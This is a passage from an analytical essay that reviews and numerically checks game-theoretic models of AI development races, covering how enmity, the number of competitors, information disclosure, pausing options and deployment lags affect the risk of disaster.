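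This assumes that a merged project acts as one developer. Forethought's *Should There Be Just One Western AGI Project?* notes that teams inside a single project might still race each other, so a merger could reduce racing by less than it seems. *AI Safety and Competition* (Choi, Jeon and Menicucci, 2026) raises another problem. In its model, competition can cause a race to the bottom, but it can also make firms wait, because each wants to learn from a rival's deployment before risking its own. Firms that maximized their joint profit would sometimes deploy more than these rivals do. The contest models above omit this effect because their developers don't learn from rivals.

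Dziuda recommends limiting the number of competitors and then supporting those that remain, so that they can afford both safety and new capabilities, according to the University of Chicago's school of public policy (UChicago Harris, 2026). In the simplified version, whether an industry is below the cutoff depends on L, a firm's loss from a disaster. If that loss is a tenth of the prize, the cutoff is twelve firms, and if it is twice the prize, even three firms are too many. A regulator therefore needs to estimate L to tell whether more resources would help.

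The claim about commitment holds up well. Suppose two developers are equal, e = 1, and one publicly binds itself to a capability share of 0.28 instead of 0.33. Its rival's best response is 0.32. The risk falls from 33% to 30%, and both developers gain. But the committed developer's payoff rises only from 0.333 to 0.337, while its rival's rises to 0.363, so each would prefer the other to commit. The commitment has to be binding because, once the rival has chosen 0.32, the first developer's best response is to return to 0.33.

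Adding a public project is a less reliable way to reduce the risk. UChicago Harris reports that a government project that puts safety before speed could encourage private competitors to be more cautious, but with two private developers and e = 1, it makes them less cautious. Suppose the project has the same budget as each of them and a capability share of 0.1. The private developers raise their shares from 0.33 to 0.36 because they now win less often, and the risk stays at about 33%. If the project's share is 0.3, theirs rise to 0.39 and the risk rises to 36%, even though the project is safer than either private developer was before it joined.

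The encouragement appears only above the critical number, where a firm is better off with a safe public victory than it would otherwise expect to be. With eight firms and an L of 0.5, a public project with ten times a firm's budget and a share of 0.1 lowers the firms' shares from 0.368 to 0.363. The risk falls from 37% to 30%, almost entirely because the project wins a quarter of the time.

### When the loosest developer sets the risk

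Polborn (2025), a co-author of that paper, had earlier reached the opposite conclusion about the number of competitors. In *Competitive development of dangerous technologies*, each player decides how loosely to restrict its technology. The chance of a disaster depends only on the loosest choice, and every player loses 1 if a disaster happens. If there is no disaster, a ratio-form contest awards a prize, and looser restrictions raise a player's chance of winning it.

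In this model, all players choose the same restrictions, even if they value the prize very differently. A player stricter than the loosest one can relax to that level without adding risk, and doing so improves its chance of winning. The player that values winning most has the strongest reason to relax restrictions further, so it alone determines how loose they all become. A cautious country therefore ends up with restrictions as loose as a reckless one's. In the worked example, by contrast, unequal developers choose different shares because each one's safety matters when it wins.

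Polborn notes that the match need not be exact if looser development also costs money, because players with much less interest in the prize may then stay behind. Having no restrictions is also always an equilibrium, because a player that tightened its rules alone would fall behind without making anyone safer. Polborn focuses on the safest equilibrium, the only one that remains if the players choose in turn.

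When the risk rises in proportion to looseness, he finds that the odds of a disaster in that equilibrium are

m·π·(N − 1)/(N(N + π))

where N is the number of players and π is the value of the prize to the keenest of them. For prizes worth no more than the loss from a disaster, these odds are highest with two players and fall as more join.

The formula comes from the slope of the payoff, so it only rules out gains from small changes. With more than two players, a player can still benefit from a large change. For example, when m is 30, π is 0.1 and N is 10, the formula gives a 21% risk. But a player that loosened its restrictions by 15% would raise its chance of winning from 10% to 88% and the risk by only three percentage points, leaving it better off. Restrictions in the safest equilibrium therefore have to be loose enough that large changes aren't worthwhile either.

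| Players | Risk from the formula | Risk after checking large steps |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 42% | 42% |
| 3 | 39% | 40% |
| 5 | 32% | 38% |
| 10 | 21% | 34% |

Two players are still the worst case here, but extra players help much less than the formula implies.

Polborn's model and the worked example give different results because they differ in who bears the losses from carelessness. In both, a small increase in effort adds less to a developer's chance of winning when there are many rivals. In Polborn's model, a careless player still suffers the full loss from a disaster, so restraint becomes relatively more attractive. In the worked example, a careless developer suffers a loss only when it deploys first. That happens less often as rivals join, and this effect outweighs the smaller gain from effort.

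The number of laboratories also affects risk in Gan's model, where any of them can cause a catastrophe that hits them all. If the industry's total hazard at a given pace doesn't depend on how many laboratories there are, each races harder when more join. If each laboratory instead adds its own fixed hazard, their research shares can fall when more join, as in Polborn's model. Total risk still rises in the cases Gan calibrates, because a catastrophe can start in more places.

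### A laggard that can wait

In all these models, developers commit to their choices once. In the preliminary paper *Safety Not Guaranteed*, Stafford, Trager and Dafoe (2022) let two states wait until they understand a technology better, which changes the effect of a gap between them.

Each state has a knowledge level of 1, 2 or 3 and may move up a level after each period. It can wait or deploy any version of the technology up to its own level. More capable versions are more likely to win, but a version at the limit of a state's knowledge is also the most dangerous. In one numerical example, the chance of causing a disaster is 11% when a state deploys at the limit and 1% when it deploys one level below. At level 3 a state has mastered the technology, which is then safe and certain to work.

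Take two states that are both at level 2. If both wait, each has an even chance of winning safely in the end, so each expects to lose half of its enmity, e/2. Suppose one of them deploys the simpler version, which ends the race in that period with probability p and causes a disaster with probability δ (included in p). Compared with waiting, it gains p·e/2 and loses δ, so deploying early pays only if

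p·e > 2δ

With p at 10% and δ at 1%, a gap between the two states affects the risk only if enmity is above 0.2. Below that, both states wait until the technology is safe.

Above that threshold, Stafford and colleagues find that the effect of a gap depends on enmity and on how well the simpler version works. When p·e is only moderately high, tied states deploy early, but a state that is behind waits because the simpler version is at the limit of that state's knowledge and carries the 11% risk. A tie is then more dangerous than a gap. When p·e is higher still, the state that is behind takes the 11% risk because it is otherwise unlikely to win, which makes a gap more dangerous than a tie. If that state catches up, the danger falls because it can use the same version at a 1% risk. The leader may also deploy sooner to end the race before its rival causes a disaster.

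Their proof needs further conditions, including a low risk for the simpler version when a state is one level above it, and it compares only the safest equilibria. Their numerical checks suggest that the pattern holds more widely.

In the worked example, by contrast, the 2-to-1 gap slightly reduced the risk at enmity levels of 1 and 0.5. The trailing developer was also less safe there, but the leader responded with more caution and won more often. A leader that fears its rival's accident may respond with less caution instead.

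Stafford and colleagues consider whether other countries should interfere when a determined laggard is close enough to gamble. In their model, helping the laggard catch up could make the world safer, and so could helping the leader pull so far ahead that the laggard gives up. They warn against relying on either, because it may work better to build institutions that reduce enmity, or to use rewards and penalties to dissuade both sides from deploying. Reducing enmity never raises the risk in the safest equilibrium, however close the race is.

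## What developers know about each other

In most of the models so far, developers know each other's resources or capabilities, and any doubt about who will deploy first comes from luck. A developer may also be unsure because it doesn't know how capable its rival is, or how capable it is itself. Luck and ignorance can produce the same win probability, but only ignorance disappears when a rival publishes its results or a spy steals them.

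### Ignorance also removes the jump

Take the 2013 model of Armstrong and colleagues, in which the team with the highest score, capability minus safety, is certain to win. Suppose there are two teams, each with a capability somewhere between 0 and μ, every value equally likely, and neither team knows either capability. If one team sets its safety d below its rival's, it loses only if the rival is more capable by more than d. Its chance of winning is therefore

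f = 1 − (1 − d/μ)²/2, for d between 0 and μ

When μ is 1.5, a team that matches its rival's safety wins half the time. Cutting its safety by 0.01 raises its chance to 50.7%, and cutting it by 0.15 raises its chance to 59.5%. If the teams knew that they were equally capable, even the smaller cut would guarantee a win. In *AI development incentive gradients are not uniformly terrible*, rk says that uncertainty about others' capabilities has a somewhat similar effect to "fuzzing" the probabilities of winning.

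When outside forecasters give a laboratory a 60% chance of deploying first, some of their uncertainty is about things the laboratory may already know. A modeller who uses that figure and treats all of the uncertainty as luck would understate how decisive the race is from the laboratories' point of view.

### When no team knows its own capability

As shown earlier, n teams that know nobody's capability gain by cutting their safety when it is above μ/(e·n). They gain by raising it when it is below, so in equilibrium

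s = μ/(e·n), or 1 if that is greater than 1

With two teams, an enmity of 1 and a μ of 1.5, safety is 0.75 and the risk of disaster is 25%. Neither team gains by changing its safety level, whether slightly or by a larger amount. Each team's expected utility is 0.375 at a safety of 0.75, but 0.367 if it drops to 0.65 and 0.370 if it rises to 0.85.

A model can assume that a team doesn't know its own capability. Armstrong and colleagues thought this was close to the real situation in 2013, when organisations knew their resources and knowledge but not how hard AI was or which route would lead to it. Emery-Xu and colleagues treat the assumption as a lower bound on what states know, since a real state probably has at least some idea of how to build a new technology.

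### When each team knows only its own

A team that knows its own capability, x, can choose its safety level, s, based on x. Suppose two teams both follow the rule s = αx, where α is a fraction to be found. Each team's score is then (1 − α)x, so the more capable team wins, and a team with capability x wins with probability x/μ.

If such a team cuts its safety by ε, its score rises by ε. It now beats rivals whose capability is up to ε/(1 − α) above its own, which adds ε/((1 − α)μ) to its chance of winning. The rivals it newly overtakes have almost the same safety as it does, so each of these extra wins is worth e·αx. The cost is ε in the cases it would have won anyway, or ε·x/μ. Setting the gain equal to the cost gives

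e·α/(1 − α) = 1

so α is 1/(1 + e). For n teams, the same steps give

s = x/(1 + e(n − 1)), or 1 if that is greater than 1

With two teams and an enmity of 1, each team's safety is half its capability. When μ is 1.5, the more capable team has an average capability of 1, so the winner's average safety is 0.5 and the risk is 50%, twice the risk when the teams know nothing.

Weak teams account for much of the increase, because a team that expects to lose has little reason to be careful. Strong teams don't make up for this by being especially safe. Even a team with the highest possible capability chooses a safety of only 0.75, the level that every team chose when none knew its capability. Strong teams give up half their advantage for safety, which narrows the range of all scores from 1.5 to 0.75, so a team that cuts safety slightly overtakes twice as many rivals.

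### When every team knows every capability

With full information, the leader's safety is its lead divided by enmity, up to a maximum of 1. When μ is 1.5 and enmity is 1, the average lead is 0.5, which would give the same 50% risk as before if safety had no maximum. The average risk is instead about 52%, because a lead of more than 1, which happens in one race in nine, makes the leader no safer than a lead of exactly 1.

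The average risk is close under private and public information, but different races are dangerous in each case. The next table gives the risk for particular pairs of teams, again with an enmity of 1 and a μ of 1.5.

| Capabilities | No information | Own capability only | Both capabilities |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 and 0.2 | 25% | 90% | 90% |
| 0.7 and 0.8 | 25% | 60% | 90% |
| 1.4 and 1.5 | 25% | 25% | 90% |
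| 0.2 and 1.3 | 25% | 35% | 0% |

When each team knows only its own capability, the most dangerous races are between two weak teams. When each also knows its rival's, the most dangerous races are between closely matched teams, however capable they are. Disclosure therefore makes a race between the two strongest teams much more dangerous and a very uneven race completely safe.

The balance between these effects depends on the range of capabilities and on enmity, as Armstrong and colleagues' formulas show for two teams:

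| Enmity | Capability range μ | No information | Private | Public |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.5 | 75% | 83% | 83% |
| 1 | 1.5 | 25% | 50% | 52% |
| 1 | 3 | 0% | 15% | 30% |
| 0.5 | 0.5 | 50% | 78% | 67% |
| 0.5 | 1.5 | 0% | 33% | 30% |
| 0.5 | 3 | 0% | 8% | 16% |

Even under the deterministic rule, telling teams about their rivals can lower the risk, as it does here when enmity is 0.5 and the range is small. At an enmity of 1, Armstrong and colleagues' formulas give exactly the same risk for private and public information when μ is 1 or less, although they say private information is safer.

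With a wide range, private information is clearly safer. Under private information, the winner takes risks only if it is weak, which requires every team to be weak, and the chance of that falls in proportion to 1/μⁿ. Under public information, one close rival is enough to make the winner take risks, and the chance of that falls only in proportion to 1/μ.

For the same reason, extra teams can make a race safer when each knows only its own capability. At an enmity of 0.5 and a μ of 6, going from two teams to five lowers the risk from 2.1% to 0.5%, because five teams are very unlikely to all be weak. At a μ of 1, the same change raises the risk from 56% to 72%.

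Armstrong and colleagues suggest encouraging teams to share information when capability matters little and enmity is low, and to keep it secret otherwise. They add that secrecy can damage the trust that agreements need. In the abstract of the 2016 journal version, they make their practical conclusions depend on whether the results "persist in more realistic models and analysis".

### Did the danger come from the jump?

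Rohin Shah, an AI safety researcher who summarized rk's post in his Alignment Newsletter, had been puzzled by the finding that teams become less safe as they learn more. Armstrong and colleagues explain it by saying that a fully informed leader takes whatever risk it needs to stay ahead of the second team. In a comment on the post, Shah accepts this but prefers a different explanation. He argues that under the deterministic rule, taking more risk produces a jump in the chance of winning, and that anything that smooths the jump, including ignorance, is likely to make the race safer.

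Shah, the commenter mentioned earlier, argues that real races mostly have no such jump, partly because nobody is sure who will win. He concludes that it probably isn't a problem if teams know somewhat more about each other. He also calls the models very simplistic and says he mainly takes from them qualitative conclusions that match his intuition in hindsight.

Shah's explanation of the 2013 result is a good one, but his conclusion about real races holds only if much of the uncertainty about who will win comes from luck in research. Disclosure doesn't remove that kind of uncertainty. If laboratories are unsure who will win because they don't know how far along their rivals are, disclosure removes the uncertainty that was smoothing the race.

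A smooth win probability can also be steep enough to be dangerous. The win probability in Emery-Xu and colleagues' logistic version of the game has no jump at any finite m, so that version is a fairly direct test of Shah's reading.

### More information in a race with luck

When m·e is 1 or less in this game, no state gains by cutting its safety below 1, whatever it knows, so Shah is right that information is harmless in that range. At higher values of m, Emery-Xu and colleagues describe two opposing effects of disclosure. States may discover that they are far apart and compete less, or that they are close and cut safety drastically to win. The table of pairs above shows the same two effects, but in this game luck changes their relative size.

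They plot the risk against m for a μ of 1.44 and an enmity of 0.9. In their figure, public information is riskier than private information when m is above about 6 and safer when m is below that. An earlier draft, *Information Hazards in Races for Advanced Artificial Intelligence* (Emery, Park and Trager, 2022), gives values on either side of the crossover. The table adds the limiting values from the 2013 formulas and the no-information risk from Emery-Xu and colleagues' formula.

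| Decisiveness m | No information | Private, as published | Public |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 0% | 36% | 31% |
| 7 | 7% | 45% | 47% |
| No limit | 20% | 49% | 49% |

(The draft gives the enmity for its two examples as 0.2, which must be a slip. At 0.2 and an m of 4, every state would be completely safe.)

Emery-Xu and colleagues explain the crossover by how quickly states respond to luck. When two states know they are close, a little more luck greatly reduces what either can gain by cutting corners, so both quickly become safer as m falls. A state that knows only its own capability sees its chance of winning change more slowly, so it adds safety more slowly. According to the draft, such a state also never learns when one side has almost no chance of winning.

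The crossover calls for caution because the chosen values happen to lie almost exactly where the deterministic rule makes private and public information equally risky. The extra danger of public information in the figure must therefore shrink to almost nothing as m grows, and a slightly different μ would change which condition is riskier in the limit. For an enmity of 0.9, the inequality printed by Emery-Xu and colleagues puts the threshold for this change at a μ of about 2.8, but the 2013 formulas put it at 1.44, so the printed inequality is probably wrong.

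The other, more serious reason is that Emery and colleagues derive the private-information solution by calculating a state's chance of winning from capabilities and luck alone, as if both states had chosen the same safety. But more capable states choose more safety, which uses up part of their lead. In the limiting solution at an enmity of 0.9, a capability lead of 0.5 becomes a performance lead of only 0.24. This makes no difference under the deterministic rule, since the more capable state still wins. At an m of 4, however, a state would win 88% of the time with a lead of 0.5 but only 72% with a lead of 0.24.

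The published article has the same formula. A rough numerical solution that includes the difference in safety, with m = 4, gives a risk of about 24% under private information, compared with the 31% under public information. If that is right, private information is also safer at m = 4, and the crossover may not exist at these values. Someone should solve the game again on a fine grid before using the figure to argue for or against disclosure.

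The comparison with no information is better supported. Emery-Xu and colleagues find that private information is at least as risky as no information at every m. They prove that states that know nothing choose a safety level at least as high as the most capable state would choose if it knew its own capability. The proof uses the doubtful formula, but the rough solution at m = 4 agrees with the result, giving a risk of 0% with no information and 24% with private information.

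The 2022 draft claimed that no information is never riskier than public information, but supported this only with plots at a few extreme values. The published version says only that no information is safer for much of the parameter space.

With m at 4 the race has no jump, yet full disclosure to states that knew nothing raises the risk from zero to 31%, so the jump was not the only source of danger. Shah was writing about giving somewhat more information to teams that already have some. For them the closest comparison is between private and public information, which is the one in doubt. All of these comparisons are between complete conditions, such as knowing a rival's capability exactly or not at all, so none of them measures the effect of publishing one more benchmark score.

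### What the proofs say about decisiveness

Emery-Xu and colleagues say that more decisive races are usually more dangerous. Under no information and private information, they state that risk always rises with decisiveness, m, unless risk is zero. Under public information, they compare only the extremes and show that risk is higher as m grows without limit than as m approaches zero, where every state is completely safe.

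The comparison covers only the extremes, so it does not rule out the slight fall in risk that the simulations show at high m. The claim for private information also needs checking, because it too relies on the formula that ignores differences in safety. For no information, with a μ of 1.44 and an enmity of 0.9, the formula gives zero risk until m is about 4.8. The risk then rises to 11% at an m of 10 and approaches 20% as m increases further.

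They also assume that both states know m. A state that wrongly believes its rival thinks the race is highly decisive may cut its own safety in response, even if it thinks luck will mostly decide who wins.

### Missiles, satellites and a secret bomb

Emery-Xu and colleagues illustrate the model with historical races, which they sort by whether capabilities were public and whether the gap was large.

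Emery-Xu, Park and Trager's example of a large gap with private information is the missile race of the 1950s. In 1957 the Soviet leader, Nikita Khrushchev, boasted that his factories were turning out missiles "like sausages", and the US Air Force believed that the Soviet Union was far ahead. The United States sped up its own programme. In 1961 it learned that the Soviet Union had four missiles to its own 40. *Information in risky technology races*, their summary for general readers, counts preventing such mistaken beliefs as a benefit of public knowledge.

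The case fits the model poorly. In the model, a state with private information is uncertain about its rival but not systematically wrong, whereas the Air Force was badly wrong. The number of missiles built serves as the evidence of risk, although Emery-Xu and colleagues themselves distinguish races to build more weapons from races to develop new ones. And after discovering its mistake, the United States went on to build more than 1,000 missiles by 1965.

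In a working paper from August 2023, Emery-Xu and colleagues wrote that Soviet leaders knew they were ahead and so developed their missiles more slowly. In the article published that November, they wrote instead that the Soviet leaders were bluffing to make the United States give up. If a model can fit both accounts, this case is a weak test of it.

Emery-Xu and colleagues use the launch of the Soviet satellite Sputnik in October 1957 as their example of a small gap that became public. President Eisenhower had given speed a low priority, but after the launch he pushed the American programme forward, and the first American satellite followed in January 1958. The example shows a government hurrying after it learned that a rival was close, but it differs from the model because the Soviet Union had already won the race to launch a satellite. In the model, states learn each other's capabilities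 before anyone has won. Emery-Xu and colleagues classify the risk as high in their table but concede in a note that the space race was probably less risky than many other technology races.

Their example of a small gap with private information is South Africa's secret nuclear weapons programme, which produced its first weapon in 1979 and five more by 1990 without setting off a race. Secrecy may well have helped prevent one, but the adversaries they name are the two superpowers, which had had nuclear weapons for decades, so it is hard to see why the gap counts as small.

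They don't estimate decisiveness, enmity or the chance of a disaster in any of these cases, which they chose to match the model's predictions. The examples illustrate what the information conditions might look like in practice, but they can't show that the model is right or where a crossover lies.

The model leaves out states' choice of what to reveal. Khrushchev made that choice in the missile case, and a laboratory makes it when it uses a new system internally for months before announcing it.

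## Where a single contest with continuous choices does not fit

Most of the models so far assume that a developer can change its safety by any amount, that only the safety of the first developer to deploy matters, and that the race ends with that deployment. Real races can violate each of these assumptions, and each violation changes the results in a different way.

### Pausing or racing

A government considering a moratorium decides whether to pause, rather than picking a level of safety from a continuous range. Roussel and colleagues, in a preprint that has not been peer reviewed, therefore model states as choosing only between a safe pause and a race with a 15% risk of disaster. They want to test the common claim that racing is in a state's own interest whatever its rival does.

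As before, a safe win is worth 1 and a safe loss is worth 1 − W, where W is the winner's advantage. A disaster is worth −C. When W is 1 and C is 2, a disaster is twice as far below a safe loss as a safe win is above it.

If both states make the same choice, a state with a lead of Δ in capability wins with probability

P = 1/(1 + exp(−Δ/σ))

where σ is the amount of noise. If only one state races, its odds are exp(B) times higher, where B is 0.15/σ. This is the logistic form with m = 1/σ.

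Suppose the rival pauses, and let Pᴿ be a state's chance of winning if it races alone. Racing gains it (Pᴿ − P)·W from winning more often. But each win now carries a 15% risk of falling from 1 to −C, which costs 0.15·(1 + C)·Pᴿ. Pausing is at least as good when the cost is no smaller than the gain, which works out as

C ≥ W(1 − P)(1 − exp(−B))/0.15 − 1

Now suppose the rival races. A state that pauses lowers its chance of winning from P to Pˢ. Each lost win costs it 0.85·W, since winning and losing are equally risky when both race. In return, it removes the 15% risk from the wins it still gets. Pausing is at least as good when

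C ≥ 0.85·W(1 − P)(exp(B) − 1)/0.15 − 1

The table gives both thresholds for two equally capable states.

| Noise σ | Winner's advantage W | Pause beside a pausing rival if C is at least | Pause beside a racing rival if C is at least |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 1 | 1.59 | 8.86 |
| 0.2 | 1 | 0.76 | 2.16 |
| 0.1 | 0.7 | 0.81 | 5.91 |

More noise makes pausing easier because racing raises a state's chance of winning by less. A state that races alone wins 82% of the time when σ is 0.1, but only 68% when σ is 0.2.

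### Four situations

When C is between the two thresholds, each state wants to do whatever the other does, so there are two equilibria, one in which both pause and one in which both race. Roussel and colleagues call this situation Trust, because each state would pause if it could rely on its rival to pause too. They use Preemption for the case where racing is the only equilibrium, and Safe Harmony for the case where both states pause.

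The remaining situation, Subversion, arises only when one developer is more capable than the other. The leader is likely to win without racing, so it pauses even if the laggard races. The laggard races whatever the leader does, because it has little chance of winning otherwise.

The next table shows which values of C produce each situation when σ is 0.1 and W is 1.

| Leader's lead | Preemption | Trust | Subversion | Safe Harmony |
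|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | below 1.59 | 1.59 to 8.86 | never | above 8.86 |
| 0.1 | below 2.79 | 2.79 to 4.31 | never | above 4.31 |
| 0.2 | below 1.35 | never | 1.35 to 3.56 | above 3.56 |

Roussel and colleagues' own formulas complicate their claim that Preemption is dominant near parity, where the temptation to cut corners peaks. Racing is the only equilibrium over the widest range of C when the lead is about 0.13, where it remains the only one until C reaches 3.1. At exact parity, both states can race at much higher values of C, but above 1.59 they could also both pause. A diplomat could help by building trust when both outcomes are possible, but not when racing is the only equilibrium.

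They also argue that states increasingly fear losing control of AI, and cite open letters, opinion polls and the Bletchley Declaration of 2023. This evidence suggests that governments see C as higher than they used to. It doesn't show whether C is closer to 1 or to 9, and two equal states would behave very differently at those values.

### How much comes from the steps

Adding C to every payoff in the model of Roussel and colleagues and dividing by 1 + C gives the payoffs of the 2013 model of Armstrong and colleagues, with an enmity of W/(1 + C). A greater loss from a disaster is therefore equivalent to a lower enmity, so a C above 1 is not the departure from the 2013 model that Roussel and colleagues present it as. The real novelty of their model is the restriction to two choices, which creates Trust.

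If two equal states could choose any level of safety, the logistic game would have a single equilibrium, with safety at 2σ(1 + C)/W or 1, whichever is lower. When σ is 0.1 and W is 1, both states would be completely safe if C is at least 4. With only two options, there are two thresholds instead of one, and they are further apart when the step between the options is larger.

| Risk of disaster when racing | Threshold beside a pausing rival | Threshold beside a racing rival |
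|---|---|---|
| 1% | 3.76 | 4.21 |
| 5% | 2.93 | 5.16 |
| 15% | 1.59 | 8.86 |
| 30% | 0.58 | 21.3 |

In this model, the risk of racing is the chance of a disaster, and it also determines how much faster a racing state goes. A riskier race is therefore less tempting to start but harder to leave once the rival has started.

When C is 5, two equal states that can only race or pause can be stuck in a race with a 15% risk. If each could also choose a safety of 0.9, a state facing a racing rival would prefer that to either racing or pausing, so the race would no longer be an equilibrium. Both states could still get stuck at 0.9, though finer steps would bring them closer to full safety. Roussel and colleagues expect that such a third option would sometimes be rational.

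A model with two options suits a decision that has only two options, such as whether to sign a treaty. If the states could choose something in between, a coordination problem in the results may come from limiting the model to two options. Two equilibria between equal developers, or a sudden change in behaviour as a parameter passes some value, are reasons to add an intermediate choice and solve the game again.

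### What the noise measures

Roussel and colleagues read σ as doubt about whether superintelligence is possible, so they conclude that such doubt makes a pause more attractive. But in their formula the two states' chances of winning always add up to 1, so σ measures only how much luck affects which state wins.

Doubt about whether superintelligence is feasible would not change the thresholds. Suppose there is a 40% chance that it is impossible, and that if it is, both states carry on as before whatever they chose. The difference in payoff between racing and pausing then shrinks by 40%, but its sign stays the same. Doubt would matter only if racing had some cost of its own, such as the money spent on a project that might fail.

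As in the other models without dates, a pause by both states also costs them nothing in delay.

### When the loser's safety counts

Roussel and colleagues note that a state that loses might go on to build its own superintelligence, which would affect the risk. The weighted average that Emery-Xu and colleagues use for races with several risky tests covers a version of this problem. The chance of avoiding a disaster is

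γ·(winner's safety) + (1 − γ)·(loser's safety)

with γ between 0.5 and 1. At 1, only the winner's safety counts, as in their main model.

The effect is easiest to see when neither state knows any capabilities and both choose the same safety s. If a state cuts its safety slightly, it wins more often, and each extra win is still worth e·s to it. But the cut now costs it less. When the state wins, its own safety counts only with weight γ. When it loses, its safety counts with weight 1 − γ, but towards a rival's success that it values at only 1 − e. Its care therefore has a total weight of

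γ + (1 − γ)(1 − e)

where it used to have a weight of 1. Emery-Xu and colleagues find that equilibrium safety falls in proportion, unless it was already at its maximum. For a highly decisive race with an enmity of 0.9 and capabilities between 0 and 1.44, safety is 0.80 when γ is 1, 0.62 when γ is 0.75, and 0.44 when γ is 0.5. The risk of disaster rises from 20% to 56%.

The paper calls this a public-good effect and compares it with pollution. Since 1985, states have cut sulphur emissions far more than nitrogen oxides. The paper attributes this to states keeping more of the benefit of their own sulphur cuts.

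When states know their own capabilities, a selection effect can add to the danger. If enmity is below 1, a weak state has some reason to be careful, because its safety matters even if it loses. Moderately strong states then take the most risk, and they win more often than weak ones.

A weighted average suits a race in which a fixed amount of risky testing is divided between the two sides. It understates the danger when each side releases a system that could cause a disaster by itself. If each system has an 80% chance of not failing and the failures are independent, the average is 80%, but the chance that neither fails is 64%.

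### Dividing the prize

As Shah argued, a developer that deploys second may still make money, so losing the race is less bad for it. But its deployment also adds another chance of disaster.

To compare these effects, suppose both developers eventually deploy, the first gets a fraction 1 − h of the prize, and the second gets h. A failure of either system destroys the whole prize. Developer 1 expects

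V₁ = s₁·s₂·[f·(1 − h) + (1 − f)·h]

With equal resources, a safety probability of 1 − r, and the ratio form with m = 1, both developers choose

r = (1 − 2h)/(3 − 2h)

| Second deployer's part of the prize | Capability share | Risk of disaster |
|---|---|---|
| 0% | 0.33 | 56% |
| 10% | 0.29 | 49% |
| 25% | 0.20 | 36% |
| 40% | 0.09 | 17% |

When only the first system could cause a disaster and the winner took everything, the risk was 33%. Here the second system can cause one too, and the second deployer has to get at least about 28% of the prize to bring the risk back down to 33%.

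If the second developer waits and copies a system that has already proved safe, its deployment adds no danger, and dividing the prize has the same effect as lowering enmity. For example, giving the second developer 25% of the prize lowers enmity from 1 to two thirds and the risk from 33% to 25%. So a modeller who treats a divided market as a reason for optimism has to say where the second system comes from.

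A contest formula may give each developer a share of the prize instead of a chance of winning it. Whether this matters depends on which systems could cause a disaster. If both systems are in use and either could cause one, a developer that cares only about its average payoff is indifferent between a 60% chance of the whole prize and a certain 60% of it. In the basic race, however, f also determines whose safety counts, so replacing the chance with a market share would leave the model without a rule for which system might fail.

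### Capability that pays in every round

A commenter on *AI development incentive gradients are not uniformly terrible* objects that the post is wrong about where the problem lies. The commenter sees a race as more like a repeated game with hundreds of rounds, in which investment in capabilities brings resources and power every round. Companies respond to short-term profit, the commenter argues, and nobody gets to build a team of 100 researchers without showing something profitable.

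This objection is to the assumption that resources are fixed. Suppose that each round a developer's budget grows by 10% of what it spends on capabilities. Two developers start with equal budgets, but one has a capability share of 0.5 and the other 0.4. Under the ratio form with m = 1, the first has a 56% chance of winning a contest held at the start. Its larger budget raises that chance to 60% after 20 rounds and 76% after 100. The same small difference in safety matters much more in a long race, even though luck is just as important in each contest.

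A reply to the comment agrees that this case is important. It adds that the post's analysis could still guide those who shape short-term incentives, such as a large company directing its divisions or a government deciding how much oversight to impose. It also suggests that a fast takeoff might be safer if everyone knew it was coming, presumably because a lead would have less time to compound.

*Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment* (2026) turns a race of this kind into a two-player game. In each round, a player chooses either safe development, which advances it 1 step, or unsafe development, which advances it 1.5. Each player earns 1 if both choose safe and 2 if both choose unsafe. If they choose differently, the safe player earns 0.6 and the unsafe player earns 2.4. The game lasts nine rounds on average, and the player who has advanced further wins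 a prize of 100. Players who finish first or tie also risk a private setback.

Unsafe development earns more in every round, whatever the other player does. Against an unsafe rival, safe play earns 1.4 less per round, or about 13 less over an average game. If those payoffs are in the same units as the prize, the prize still outweighs that loss, so this design is only a weak test of the commenter's idea. As the title indicates, the experiment links unsafe choices to falling behind, which a player can observe only in a race with more than one round. But the setback hurts only the player who suffers it, so the game provides little evidence about a disaster that would hit both.

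### Racing and pacing

Fudenberg and Koh (2026), in *Cooperating Against Catastrophe*, go further and remove the winner. Two firms earn profits continuously and can change their speed of development at any time, between 0 and 1. A safety threshold, which represents the state of alignment research or of society's preparations, rises at a fixed speed g below 1. There is no risk as long as the more advanced firm stays at or below the threshold. When that firm is above it, a disaster that would end both firms' profits arrives at a rate that may rise with the firm's distance above the threshold.

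Each firm's profit grows at a rate α times its own speed and shrinks at a rate β times its rival's, with α larger than β. Suppose the firms start level with each other and with the threshold, and write d for the discount rate. If both keep pace with the threshold forever, each firm's future profits are worth

1/(d − g(α − β))

times its current profit. If both race and the disaster rate above the threshold is a constant λ, they are worth

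1/(d + λ − (α − β))

Both firms do better by pacing when λ is above (1 − g)(α − β), the extra profit growth the two firms get from racing together. Below that level, racing is an equilibrium and no agreement to pace can last, because either firm could guarantee itself more by racing.

The cutoff is higher for a leading firm whose rival will never slow down. Staying at the safe speed reduces the leader's profit growth by (1 − g)α, because its own capability grows more slowly while its rival keeps advancing. The leader will still slow down if λ is above (1 − g)α. Between the two cutoffs, racing and pacing are both equilibria.

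In one of Fudenberg and Koh's examples, α is 2, β is 1, g is 0.5 and d is 3, so the cutoffs are 0.5 and 1. The disaster rate rises with distance, and they summarize it with an effective hazard of 0.9, the constant rate at which racing would be worth the same. Pacing is worth 0.40 times current profit and racing about 0.34. But if a leader slowed down until its rival caught up and the two then raced, the leader would get 0.3396, compared with 0.3448 from racing immediately. The leader therefore has no reason to slow down first unless doing so changes what its rival does later.

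Above the higher cutoff, always racing is no longer an equilibrium, but this doesn't guarantee safety. Under the pacing strategy, tied firms that are slightly above the threshold pause to let safety catch up. If they start far above it, waiting isn't worthwhile and they race forever. The outcome can therefore depend on the starting point, which a model with one choice and one win probability cannot represent.

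Fudenberg and Koh also find that faster safety progress, a higher disaster rate and more patient firms favour pacing. But when the disaster rate rises in proportion to distance, the racing equilibrium can still exist no matter how close g is to 1.

### A delay before deployment

Firms can sustain pacing by threatening to race. Each keeps to the safe speed as long as the other does, and if either departs from it, both race forever. The threat is credible when the disaster rate never exceeds (1 − g)α, and it then works if pacing is worth at least as much as racing at every stage.

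The threat of punishment depends on the rival noticing that a firm has sped up, so Fudenberg and Koh add a fixed lag between developing a model internally and deploying it. A firm that secretly speeds up can race for the whole lag before its rival notices, which gives it a lead of (1 − g) times the lag. A longer lag therefore lets the firm gain more before the punishment starts.

With the numbers above and a constant disaster rate, their formula gives the longest lag at which pacing can survive:

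| Disaster rate above the threshold | Longest lag that sustains pacing |
|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0 |
| 0.6 | 0.09 |
| 0.75 | 0.27 |
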